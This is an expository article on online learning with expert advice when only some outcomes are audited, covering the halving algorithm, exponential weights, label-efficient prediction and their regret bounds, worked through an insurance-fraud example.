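# Weighting experts' advice when only some outcomes are revealed

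## Learning whom to trust when every outcome is seen

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning and game theory. A learner answers a long series of questions, hears several experts' predictions before each answer, and must learn along the way how much weight to give each expert. Suppose ten forecasters predict whether each of 10,000 insurance claims is fraudulent, and the learner must then make its own prediction about each claim. An investigator could establish the truth about any claim but has time to check only about 300, so nobody finds out who was right about the other 9,700. The theory of how many claims to check, and which ones, grew out of a simpler problem in which the learner sees the correct answer after every question, and it still uses that problem's tools.

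### Experts, loss and regret

In their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) credit the simpler problem to De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman; Littlestone and Warmuth; and Vovk, who worked in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its roots go back to the 1950s, when James Hannan and David Blackwell studied how to play a game repeatedly against an unknown opponent.

In this literature, an expert is any source of predictions, competent or not, such as a person, a rule of thumb or an AI model. In each of T rounds, N experts make predictions, the learner makes its own, and then everyone sees the outcome (the true answer). The learner and each expert take a loss between 0 and 1, which for yes-or-no questions is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) uses the weather as an example. Every morning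 the learner hears the experts' forecasts and states its own chance of rain, and every evening it takes its loss.

They assume nothing about how the outcomes arise. The rain may follow a pattern, follow no pattern, or be chosen by an opponent who wants the learner to fail. A count of errors alone is then a poor measure of the learner, because every method errs about half the time if the outcomes come from coin tosses. So the learner is judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that did best over all the rounds. If the learner errs on 2,300 claims and the best of the ten forecasters errs on 2,200, the learner's regret is 100.

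There is reason to hope that regret can stay small. A sequence that looks random to the learner will usually look random to the experts too, as long as there are not too many of them, so the learner does little worse than they do. The difficult sequences have some structure that one expert has spotted. On those, the learner has to notice quickly that this expert is doing well and copy it.

### One faultless expert

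In the easiest case, at least one expert never errs, but the learner does not know which. Under the halving algorithm, the learner keeps a list of the experts that have made no errors so far, answers with the majority of that list, and removes every expert that turns out to be wrong. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the listed experts were wrong, so the learner removes them. The list starts with N experts and never loses the faultless one, so the learner can err at most log₂ N times.

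For ten forecasters, log₂ N is about 3.3, so there can be at most three errors. The first error leaves at most five forecasters, the second at most two, and the third only the faultless one. This limit does not depend on the number of questions.

Barzdin and Freivalds studied this kind of scheme in 1972. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) point out in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that if even the best expert sometimes errs, the learner eventually removes every expert from the list and has nobody left to follow. It could start again with the full list each time, but it would then lose everything it has learned about how often each expert errs.

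A learner can reduce an expert's influence after each error instead of ending it. Each expert starts with weight 1, the learner gives the answer with more total weight behind it, and each error multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of one half, the learner makes at most about 2.4 × (log₂ N + L*) errors, where N is the number of experts and L* is the number of errors by the best one. This guarantee holds even when every expert makes errors, but it allows the learner more than twice as many errors as the best expert. If the best of ten forecasters errs 1,000 times, the learner could make about 2,417 errors.

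No choice of factor gets that multiple below two, because the learner is predictable. Suppose one expert always answers yes and another always answers no. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can make it wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two experts is wrong in at most half of them. The learner can avoid this by randomising, answering yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. This amounts to drawing an expert at random, in proportion to weight, and repeating its answer.

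### Exponential weights

The standard form of the method is exponential weights. After each outcome, the learner multiplies every expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η is positive. An expert with total loss L therefore has weight exp(−ηL), regardless of the order in which the losses came. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, showed that such multiplicative updates work for any loss between 0 and 1. Their example is a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and splits each stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing.

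The example of the updates below uses the advice and outcomes from the first three rounds of an exercise in Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts*, with three experts, A, B and C. The learning rate is ln 2, about 0.69, so each error halves that expert's weight.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Advice of A, B, C | Share of weight on yes | Outcome | Learner's chance of error | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
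| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no | 2/3 | yes | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | no, yes, no | 2/5 | yes | 3/5 | 1/2, 1, 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1, 1/4 | yes, no, yes | 3/7 | no | 3/7 | 1/4, 1, 1/8 |

After three rounds, B has made no errors, A two and C three. B's share of the total weight has risen from a third to 73%. The learner's chances of error add up to about 1.36, which is also the learner's expected regret because B's loss is zero. Such a high learning rate is risky over a longer run. B errs in the next round of the exercise, and a learner that had put nearly all its weight on B would probably err too.

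For T rounds the expected regret obeys

expected regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. The best expert ends with weight exp(−ηL*), so W ends at least that high. Let p be the share of the weight on the wrong answer in a given round, which is also the learner's chance of error. The update multiplies W by 1 − p + p × exp(−η), which is at most exp(−ηp + η²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The values of p over all T rounds add up to the learner's expected loss L, so W ends no higher than N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8). The lower bound on W cannot exceed the upper bound, so taking logarithms and dividing by η gives L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8.

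The two terms pull in opposite directions. With a small η the learner takes a long time to leave bad experts, and ln N / η is large. With a large η it overreacts to errors that were only bad luck, and ηT / 8 is large. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = √(8 ln N / T). At that value the terms are equal and their sum is

√(T ln N / 2).

With ten experts and 10,000 questions, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.7, so the learner should expect at most about 107 more errors than the best expert, or roughly one per hundred questions. At this rate, a single error reduces an expert's weight by only 4%, but an expert that makes a hundred more errors than the best expert has about 1.4% of the best expert's weight. Four times as many questions would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on regret per question.

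*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes the small regret of exponential weights as "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". The regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, whereas Hannan's bound from the 1950s was proportional to the number of options.

A learner that does not know T in advance can lower η over the rounds, which roughly doubles the bound. If it knows that the best expert will err rarely, it can do much better with a higher η. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound of √(2L* ln N) + ln N for that case, which is about 24 when the best of ten forecasters errs 100 times. Both kinds of bound are still in everyday use, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) builds on them to address a different problem.

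### What a regret bound guarantees

The bound of 107 holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks round by round after seeing the learner's earlier answers. It applies to the average over the learner's random draws, so an unlucky learner can do worse. A bound that holds with 95% probability is about 122 errors higher, for a total of about 230.

No method can lower the figure of 107 below about 77. Suppose a coin decides each outcome and the ten forecasters also answer by tossing coins. Any learner then expects 5,000 errors, while the best of the ten forecasters averages about 4,923 by luck alone, so the expected regret is about 77. As the numbers of rounds and experts grow, the ratio between the two figures approaches 1, and in that sense exponential weights cannot be improved. Finding the exactly optimal strategy for a small, fixed number of experts is harder, and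 researchers are still working on it. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026) deals with five experts, and *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) deals with larger numbers.

The coin-tossing forecasters also show that a learner can meet its regret bound and still give useless answers. The learner stays within 107 errors of the best expert, as the theorem guarantees, but low regret only means doing nearly as well as that expert. The bound holds even if the best expert is wrong on half the claims, or if all ten experts miss the same kind of fraud.

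The bound also compares the learner with a single expert over the whole run. If one forecaster is excellent on motor claims and another on house fires, the learner isn't guaranteed to do as well as someone who follows each on their stronger type of claim. This can be easy to fix, because a rule such as "follow the third forecaster on motor claims and the seventh on house fires" can be added to the list as another expert. Ten forecasters and two kinds of claim give 100 such rules, and with 100 experts the bound rises only from 107 to 152.

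Regret compares the learner with the best forecaster only on the outcomes that actually happened. If fraudsters adapt to the learner's answers, following that forecaster from the start might have led to different claims, and regret does not measure how the learner would have done on those.

### When outcomes stay hidden

Every update so far needed the outcome, because without it the learner has no grounds for changing any expert's weight. On a yes-or-no question, each outcome is valuable because it determines the losses of all ten forecasters at once. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023), the learner and the experts incur losses on every round, whether or not the learner looks at the outcome. Regret therefore still covers all ten thousand claims, including the 9,700 that nobody investigated.

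Outcomes can go missing in four ways, and the differences matter for what the learner can infer from the ones it does see.

- The learner may choose which outcomes to pay for, as in the insurance case; each such check is an audit, and the learner either has a budget of m audits or audits each round with some probability q, in which case it can divide an audited loss by q to make up for the rounds it skipped.
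- The learner's own action may decide what it sees, as when a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, or when the learner in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) sees the outcome only on rounds where it ventures a prediction instead of abstaining.
- Outcomes may arrive late or never, as with a forecast about the year 2100, so that the learner has to go on answering new questions long before it can score the old ones.
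- Somebody else may select which outcomes come to light, as when an insurer hears about its wrong refusals only from the customers who appeal, and those customers may be quite unlike the ones who give up.

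## A limited number of checks and one faultless expert (1997)

A program can collect thousands of web documents or speech recordings, but a person has to read or listen to each one to label it. With such tasks in mind, Helmbold and Panizza changed the prediction game in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (1997). The learner still hears the experts and gives its answer, but then decides whether to see the outcome. Helmbold and Panizza were the first to count these checks, or audits, against the learner separately from its wrong answers.

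In most earlier work on choosing which outcomes to check, the cases were drawn at random and the learner could wait for an informative one. Here an opponent may pick the cases, and the learner has to answer all of them, including those whose outcomes it doesn't check. The closest earlier model was apple tasting, where the learner sees the outcome only if it answers yes.

Helmbold and Panizza assume that all answers are yes or no, and that the learner knows from the start that at least one of the N experts is right on every round, but not which one. As in the halving algorithm, the learner keeps a list of experts it has never caught in an error, but here it can catch errors only on audited rounds. If everyone on the list agrees, their answer must be right because the list includes the faultless expert, so the learner has no reason to audit.

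### Wrong answers that cost nothing

The model does not charge the learner for a wrong answer on a round that it audits. The thought is that the learner may be able to wait for the outcome before it acts, as an insurer can hold back a payment until the investigator reports. Helmbold and Panizza therefore use "mistakes" for wrong answers on unaudited rounds only, and "total error" for all wrong answers. The two are related by

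mistakes ≤ total error ≤ mistakes + audits.

With 300 audits, the two counts differ by at most 300. In what follows, a mistake is always a wrong answer that nobody checked.

This way of counting can make a large difference once no expert is faultless. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that can send at most m of its T posts to human reviewers and must moderate the rest automatically. The reviewer's verdict arrives before the platform acts, so on reviewed posts the platform can avoid errors that still count against its best automatic rule. If the platform learns only from reviewed posts, its regret is of order T²/m² once m is above roughly T^(2/3). A learner that must act before seeing the verdict has regret of order T/√m. For 10,000 posts and 1,000 reviews, leaving out constants, that is 100 against 316. Seeing the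 verdict first helps most on sequences where every single rule errs often, which are also the hardest sequences for the learner. With only 300 reviews, the order of the regret does not improve.

### Why the number of rounds matters

A learner that audits whenever the listed experts disagree never ends up with a wrong answer, because it either knows the answer or looks it up. Each audit removes at least one expert from the list, so there can be at most N − 1 audits. If one of the ten forecasters in the insurance example were faultless, nine investigations would be enough for any number of claims. The learner could still give up to three wrong answers before investigations, but the investigator would correct them all.

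An opponent can force the learner to use all of those audits. It has one listed expert say yes and all the others say no, and repeats this every round until the learner audits. If the learner is certain to audit eventually, the opponent makes the outcome no. The audit then removes only the lone dissenter, and the opponent moves on to the next expert. If there is some chance that the learner never audits, the opponent makes the outcome yes. The dissenter is then right, and a learner that follows the majority without auditing keeps making mistakes for as long as the game lasts.

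So if the game has no end, the learner must either make about N − 1 audits in expectation or accept an unlimited number of mistakes. Any useful statement about a smaller audit budget has to involve T.

### How mistakes fall as audits increase

For a fixed T, Helmbold and Panizza use the same idea to prove a lower bound. Let m be the expected number of audits, with m at most N/3, and suppose the learner follows the majority of its list. Before the game, the opponent chooses 3m of the experts and picks one of them at random to be faultless. It divides the game into 3m blocks of equal length. In each block, a different one of the 3m experts says yes while all other experts say no.

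The learner answers no throughout, so in the faultless expert's block it is wrong on every round, of which there are T/(3m). Only an audit inside that block would help. Since the learner has on average m audits for 3m blocks, the chance that it audits in the right one is at most a third. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 2/3 × T/(3m), or

2T / (9m).

A very simple rule comes fairly close to this. Whenever the listed experts disagree, the learner follows the majority and audits with probability q = m/T. If the majority is wrong and the learner audits, at least half of the list goes. On average the learner makes 1/q − 1 mistakes before it catches one wrong majority, and it can halve the list at most log₂ N times. That gives at most

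(T − m) log₂ N / m

expected mistakes, for at most m expected audits.

Ten forecasters are too few to illustrate these bounds with 300 audits, because nine audits would be enough to identify the faultless one. Suppose instead that the insurer has 1,000 automatic rules for spotting fraud, one of them faultless, with 10,000 claims and 300 audits as before. The lower bound is then about 7 mistakes, and the simple rule guarantees at most about 322. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly 4.5 × log₂ N, or about 45 for 1,000 fraud rules.

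Some of that gap comes from auditing every disagreement at the same rate. Suppose 999 rules say no, one says yes, and the one is right. A single audit then removes the other 999, so the learner can afford to audit such rounds rarely. If the list splits evenly, an audit removes only half of it, and the learner needs to look more often. Helmbold and Panizza set a target M for the number of mistakes and audit with probability

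q = log₂ N / (log₂ N + M log₂(1/r)),

where r is the share of the list in the minority. With the same 300 expected audits, this brings the guarantee down from 322 mistakes to about 59. The learner then audits an even split about 14% of the time and a single dissenter among 1,000 less than 2% of the time. If T is large enough compared with N, the improved guarantee is within a constant factor of the lower bound. Castro and colleagues later derived a rule of the same kind that limits all wrong answers, audited or not, to log₂ N on average.

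### Why audits have to be random

Both rules audit at random, which the learner needs to do when audits are scarce. Suppose it audits only the claims on a list it has published in advance. One of its three experts is faultless, and the other two are right on every listed claim and wrong on every other. The audits never expose the two bad experts, so the learner follows their majority and is wrong on all 9,700 unaudited claims. If the learner audits 3% of disagreements at random instead, it should expect about 32 mistakes before an audit exposes both bad experts.

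Keeping the list of audits secret is not enough if the opponent can work it out. A learner that audits the first 300 claims, or every claim on which at least a third of the experts dissent, is as predictable as one that audits on fixed dates. An opponent that knows any fixed rule can make the majority wrong on exactly the claims the learner won't audit. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in their later treatment of the problem, therefore also require the learner to randomise its audits. The experts must not be able to foresee the draw when they answer.

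People who know when they will be checked sometimes behave like this, though experts who only make honest errors would not. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run only once every six days, on a fixed cycle. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days without monitoring. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

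The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) noted that the EPA publishes its monitoring schedule online, so polluters can time their emissions to avoid it. The office found that average air quality was worse when monitors were off at 35.7% of the intermittently monitored sites. This is weaker evidence than Zou's, since some sites would show that pattern by chance, and the office did not accuse any particular site of malicious behaviour. Still, monitoring on random days would remove the opportunity to time emissions around the schedule, and it would not require more measurements.

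### A game with a hard cap

The rules above keep to the budget only on average. Helmbold and Panizza's main result is for a learner that must never exceed it. They find the best possible strategy by treating the problem as a game against the opponent.

The smallest interesting case has three experts, one audit and two rounds left. On the first of these rounds, A and B say yes and C says no. The learner answers yes and audits with probability q.

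- If A and B are right and the learner audits, C is out, but A and B can disagree on the last round. With no audit left, the learner has to toss a coin, which costs half a mistake on average.
- If A and B are right and the learner does not audit, it can use its audit on the last round and makes no mistakes at all.
- If A and B are wrong and the learner audits, only C remains, and again there are no mistakes.
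- If A and B are wrong and the learner does not audit, it has made one mistake, and the saved audit protects it on the last round.

The learner therefore expects q/2 mistakes if the majority is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. The opponent will choose whichever is larger, so the learner does best to make them equal. They are equal when the audit probability q is 2/3, and the learner then expects 1/3 of a mistake.

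The general case repeats this calculation. Write V(n, t, m) for the expected number of mistakes under best play with n experts on the list, t rounds left and m audits left. V is zero if only one expert remains, and also if there are at least as many audits as rounds. With two or more experts and no audits it is t/2, since the learner can only toss coins. In all other cases the opponent picks the size i of the minority, the learner picks q, and V is the larger of

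q × V(n − i, t − 1, m − 1) + (1 − q) × V(n, t − 1, m), if the majority is right, and

q × V(i, t − 1, m − 1) + (1 − q) × (1 + V(n, t − 1, m)), if the majority is wrong.

Setting the two equal gives the best audit probability,

q = 1 / (1 + V(n − i, t − 1, m − 1) − V(i, t − 1, m − 1)).

The recurrence has no known closed form, but its solution has a convenient property:

V(n, t, m) = (t − m) × V(n, m + 1, m).

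The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds that the learner cannot audit. With three experts and one audit, the expected number of mistakes is 1/3 when one round goes unaudited, and 33 in a game of 100 rounds, where 99 go unaudited. The learner audits with probability 2/101, or about 2%, when 100 rounds are left, and this rises to 2/3 when two are left. Auditing early is risky because, if the majority turns out to be right, the learner is left with two experts and 99 rounds of coin tosses.

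Because of this property, the learner can prepare a table with about N² entries before the game, however large T is, and look up each audit probability when needed. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the recurrence gives the following values.

| Audits allowed | Expected mistakes under best play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4,999 |
| 3 | 3,332 |
| 5 | 1,874 |
| 8 | 999 |
| 9 | 0 |

The first two audits barely help the learner, because the opponent splits the list as evenly as it can both times and still leaves at least two experts who can disagree for the rest of the game. The ninth audit prevents 999 mistakes, because with nine the learner can check every disagreement.

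For larger problems, a lower bound on V is easier to compute than V itself. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 claims and a hard cap of 300 audits, the bound is 33 mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza conjectured that V is never more than twice this bound, but could not prove it.

The best strategy rarely randomises its answers. It follows the majority, and tosses a coin only if the experts on the list split evenly or the audits have run out. Randomising more answers helps a lot when the learner sees every outcome, but it gives no further advantage here because the opponent cannot tell whether the learner will notice a wrong majority.

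### When the best expert sometimes errs

All of these results assume that one expert is always right. Without that assumption, the learner can strike the best expert off its list, as the halving algorithm can. Agreement among the remaining experts also no longer shows that they are right, but the learner still never audits a claim on which they all agree. Once only one expert is left, it follows that expert without further checks. An expert who is wrong on one audited claim in five has a 13% chance of passing nine audits in a row. A learner that followed such an expert could make about 2,000 mistakes on the remaining claims without checking any of them.

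The assumption that one expert is faultless becomes more plausible if experts may decline to answer, since an expert then only has to be right when it does answer. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can pass a difficult case to a slower, more reliable process, such as a human reviewer or a further medical test. The learner sees the outcome only for the cases it passes on, and passing a case on does not count as a mistake. They compare the learner with the rule that passes on the fewest cases while making no mistakes. Such a rule always exists, because one can add a rule that passes on every case.

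Their learner keeps a list of rules it has not caught in an error, much as in the 1997 model, and refers some cases at random to test them. For any μ between 0 and 1, it can limit its mistakes over T cases to about T^μ by accepting about T^(1−μ) more referrals than the best faultless rule. For 10,000 cases, leaving out constants and the number of rules, that could mean 100 mistakes and 100 extra referrals, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra referrals. No method can improve how this trade-off depends on T. However, for the method that achieves it against any opponent, their bound on mistakes grows at least in proportion to the number of rules, whereas the 1997 bound grew only with the logarithm of that number.

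For experts that answer every time and err rarely, Helmbold and Panizza refer to a conversion in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1996). If the learner knows that the best expert errs at most k times, it replaces each expert with variants that copy the expert but give the opposite answer on up to k rounds. One variant of the best expert reverses exactly that expert's errors. Because this variant is faultless, the learner can run the halving algorithm on the variants.

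Even if k is 1, ten forecasters and 10,000 claims produce 100,010 variants, so the guarantee that N − 1 audits are enough is useless, because there are fewer claims than that. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so with k = 10, a learner that sees every outcome makes at most 114 errors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lower this to 27 by using only variants whose reversals fall on rounds where the learner itself errs. They also avoid writing out the variants by setting each expert's weight to the number of its variants that remain, which is a sum of binomial coefficients.

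This also works with random audits. If the learner updates the list only after audited errors, it can make at most 27 of them, and at an audit rate of 3% it makes about 32 unaudited mistakes for each one. The learner should then expect at most about 870 mistakes, which is far more than the zero possible with nine audits and a faultless forecaster, but much better than tossing a coin.

However, the learner has to know k in advance, and the method suits only nearly faultless experts. *Binomial Weighting*, a short explanation of the technique, points out that the method is still subject to the factor of two that limits every learner with predictable answers.

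## Random checks when no expert is faultless (2004–2005)

The 1997 rules assume that one expert is always right. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) drops that assumption and goes back to exponential weights. An opponent may still choose the outcomes, and the learner must still answer all T questions while seeing only about m outcomes. The learner now aims for low regret, so every wrong answer counts, including those on audited rounds.

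### Making audited rounds stand in for the rest

Before the first round, the learner sets the audit probability q to m/T and chooses a learning rate η. It then does the following in every round.

1. It draws an expert at random, in proportion to weight, and repeats that expert's answer.
2. It tosses a biased coin that tells it to audit with probability q.
3. If it audits, it divides each expert's loss by q and multiplies the expert's weight by exp(−η × loss / q). If it doesn't audit, it leaves all the weights alone.

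The coin takes no account of the advice, the weights or earlier results. (Later methods audit more often when the experts disagree.)

Dividing by q is called inverse-probability weighting. With 300 audits for 10,000 claims, q is 3%, so an audited error counts as 33.3 errors and an unaudited error counts as none. On average this comes out right, because the expected value of the estimated loss is

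q × (loss / q) + (1 − q) × 0 = loss.

The estimate is therefore unbiased in every round, and so is the total. If one forecaster errs on 60 of 300 audited claims and another on 75, the learner estimates that they made 2,000 and 2,500 errors overall. As in the 1997 game, the experts and the opponent must not be able to predict the audits.

### The regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight W, as in the setting where the learner sees every outcome. W starts at N and ends no lower than any single expert's final weight, which is exp(−η × that expert's estimated total loss).

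In each round the update multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−ηx), where x is an expert's estimated loss. Write u for the weighted average of x in that round, and v for the weighted average of x². Since exp(−z) is at most 1 − z + z²/2 for any z ≥ 0, the multiplier is at most 1 − ηu + η²v/2. No estimated loss exceeds 1/q, so v is at most u/q. Write U for the sum of u over all rounds. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and comparing the two limits on W gives

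U − (estimated loss of any expert) ≤ ln N / η + ηU / (2q).

Now take expected values. The estimates are unbiased, so the expert's estimated loss becomes its true loss, and U becomes the learner's own expected loss, which cannot exceed T. Since q = m/T, the result is

expected regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT² / (2m).

The two terms are equal when η = √(2m ln N) / T, and their sum is then

T√(2 ln N / m).

For ten forecasters, 10,000 claims and 300 audits, η is about 0.0037 and the bound is about 1,239 errors, compared with 107 when the learner saw every outcome. Each audited error reduces a forecaster's weight by about 12%, so a forecaster with 60 audited errors ends up with 6.4 times the weight of one with 75.

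Half of the 1,239 comes from a loose step in the proof. The weights change only on audited rounds, so the learner is in effect running ordinary exponential weights on a random sample of about m rounds, with learning rate η/q. The earlier bound for ten experts and 300 fully observed rounds is √(300 × ln 10 / 2), or about 18.6 errors. Each audited round stands for 33.3 rounds, which makes about 620 errors in total. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, proved this tighter bound,

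T√(ln N / (2m)),

for a learning rate twice as high. If the learner audits every round, so that m = T, it becomes exactly the full-feedback bound of √(T ln N / 2).

Both bounds are pessimistic if the best expert rarely errs, because the last step of the proof replaced the learner's loss with T. Suppose the best of the ten forecasters errs on only 100 claims, and the learner halves an expert's weight after each audited error. Keeping the learner's actual loss in the inequality limits its expected errors to about 322, for a regret of about 222. But the learner needs to know in advance that some forecaster is that good, because halving cuts the weights too sharply if the best one errs on 2,200 claims.

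The learner also doesn't need to draw a new expert in every round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a "lazy" version that keeps the same expert until the next audit. It has the same expected bound if the outcomes are fixed in advance, but the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who reacts to the learner's answers. An insurer using this version would consult only one forecaster on most claims, and all ten only on the claims it audits.

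### Why no method can do much better

The matching lower bound starts from a problem with two experts, one who always says yes and one who always says no. Each outcome is an independent flip of a coin slightly biased toward one answer, and the learner isn't told which. The learner can find out which expert is better only by looking at outcomes, and it can look at no more than m of them.

The difficulty is greatest if the bias is just too small for m audits to reveal. With a larger bias the learner would soon notice it, and with a smaller one it would lose little by following the wrong expert. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set the chance of the commoner answer to 1/2 + 1/(4√m), which is 51.4% for 300 audits. The learner can then expect the commoner answer to lead by about nine among its 300 audited outcomes, while chance alone typically shifts that lead by about 17. They show that any learner will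 pick the worse expert at least 28% of the time. The gap Δ between the two experts is 1/(2√m), so the expected regret is at least

0.28 × T / (2√m) = 0.14 × T/√m,

or about 81 errors in this case. Audibert and Bubeck's upper bound for two experts is 340.

To make the lower bound depend on the number of experts, the proof divides the questions into log₂ N kinds and secretly chooses which answer is more common for each kind. There is one expert for every possible combination of answers. With 1,024 experts there are ten kinds of question, so 300 audits leave only about 30 for each kind. The opponent can therefore hide a bias about √10 times larger than with a single kind, and the regret grows to the order of T√(ln N / m). This matches the upper bound in T, N and m, up to a constant factor.

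*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives a lower bound with a fairly good constant for a learner that follows one expert in each round and judges the experts only by their losses. For ten experts and 300 audits, this bound is about 164 errors. The upper bound is about 620, so a better method could reduce the guaranteed regret by at most a factor of four in this example.

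### How many audits are enough

Dividing the bound by T gives the average excess loss, meaning the learner's extra errors per question compared with the best expert. It is at most √(2 ln N / m), and T has dropped out. To keep the average excess loss below ε, the learner therefore needs about

m = 2 ln N / ε²

audits, however long the run. An opinion poll is similar, because the sample it needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

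| Number of experts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 461 | 1,842 | 46,052 |
| 100 | 921 | 3,684 | 92,103 |
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 5,526 | 138,155 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 11,052 | 276,310 |

With ten experts and a tolerance of five extra errors per hundred claims, the insurer needs about 1,842 audits, which is 18% of 10,000 claims but less than 0.2% of a million. Tightening the tolerance to one extra error per hundred multiplies the number of audits by 25, making it larger than the 10,000 claims in the shorter run. Increasing the number of experts from ten to a million multiplies the number of audits by only six. With Audibert and Bubeck's constant, every number in the table falls to a quarter, so 1,842 becomes about 461.

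The number of experts would matter much more if an audit revealed only the loss of the expert the learner followed. Audibert and Bubeck show that the best possible regret is then of order T√(N/m) against outcomes fixed in advance, so a learner with a million experts would need about 100,000 times as many audits as a learner with ten to reach the same regret.

The formula also determines how much the learner should reduce an expert's weight after an audited error. At the best learning rate, η/q equals √(2 ln N / m), which is also the guaranteed average excess loss. A learner with enough audits to guarantee an average excess loss of at most 0.05 reduces an expert's weight by about 5% for each audited error, and one that can guarantee only 0.2 reduces it by about 18%.

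An average excess loss of 0.05 per claim still adds up to 500 extra errors in 10,000 claims and 50,000 in a million. The full-feedback bound grows only with √T, but matching it takes many more audits. By Audibert and Bubeck's bound, a learner that accepts twice the full-feedback regret must audit a quarter of all rounds, or 2,500 claims out of 10,000 and 250,000 out of a million.

Castro and colleagues point out that, by the lower bound, any method whose regret grows no faster than √T must audit a number of rounds proportional to T on some sequences. A fixed number of audits can therefore guarantee an error rate within a fixed margin of the best expert's, but matching the guarantee possible with full feedback requires auditing a fixed share of all rounds.

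### How far luck can move the result

The bounds so far hold on average over the learner's coin tosses, and the number of audits is also an average. With q at 3%, the learner makes 300 audits on average, with a standard deviation of 17, and exceeds 300 almost half the time. If 300 is a hard limit, the learner has to plan for fewer. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's rule would set q to about 2.5%, for an average of 249 audits, which keeps the chance of needing more than 300 to about 1%.

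Luck also affects which expert looks best. Suppose two forecasters disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, and the first is right on 550 of those. The first makes 100 fewer errors than the second, but the learner audits only about 30 of the disagreements. On average, the first is right on 16.5 of the audited disagreements and the second on 13.5. However, about one time in four, the second will be right on more of them, and the learner will then give it more weight.

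A small q makes each of these accidents matter more, because the learner multiplies every audited loss by 1/q. If it kept the learning rate that suits full feedback, η = 0.043, one audited error at q = 3% would remove 76% of an expert's weight. Errors in the first two audits would leave the expert with 6% of its starting weight. The best η therefore falls along with q, and at η = 0.0037 the same two errors leave the expert with 78%.

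Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays within its audit budget and its regret is at most

2T√(ln N / m) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / m).

This bound has the same order as the bound in expectation, but its constants are much worse. For ten experts, 10,000 claims and 95% confidence, 3,000 audits guarantee a regret of at most about 3,390, whereas the bound in expectation is 392. With 300 audits the formula gives more than 10,000, so it provides no useful guarantee. These figures come from a chain of worst-case inequalities, and they don't imply that regret in a typical run would be anywhere near this high.

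The difference matters most when the opponent can react to the learner's behaviour. In that case, the bound in expectation compares the learner with each expert's average loss over possible runs. The best expert in a single run may have a lower loss than any expert's average, and the bound doesn't cover the regret against that expert. Averaging a high-probability bound over all confidence levels does cover it.

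Earlier algorithms had to be tuned to one chosen confidence level, and deriving a bound on expected regret from them added a term in ln T. Audibert and Bubeck removed that term by finding a setting of η and q that works for every confidence level at once. With at most m audits, they bound the expected regret by T√(27 ln(6N) / m). For ten experts and 300 audits, this bound is about 6,070, which is still weak, but the earlier method gave a bound above 10,000.

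### Sequences without an end

So far, the learner has known T and could spread its audits evenly. If the questions never stop, one can instead ask whether its average regret approaches zero. In the 1997 game, a learner facing an endless sequence with fewer than N − 1 audits could keep making mistakes forever. Here, total regret may still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

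In the conference paper *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) showed that order ln T × (ln ln T)² audits in the first T rounds is enough. In the journal version, the number of audits grows only slightly faster than a logarithm. The book's condition is that the number grows faster than log T × log log T.

The learner does this by dividing time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starting over in each with a new audit budget. The first million rounds contain about 20 periods and the first trillion about 40, so a modest budget for each adds up to very few audits.

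The number of audits per period can't stay constant, though, because the average regret within a period depends on it. In the proof, the bound fails in period r with a probability of at most 1/(1 + r)². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the bound fails in only finitely many periods. Making failure less likely in each successive period adds a term of order ln r to the bound, and the number of audits per period must grow faster than that term. Since r is about log₂ T, this accounts for the factor log log T.

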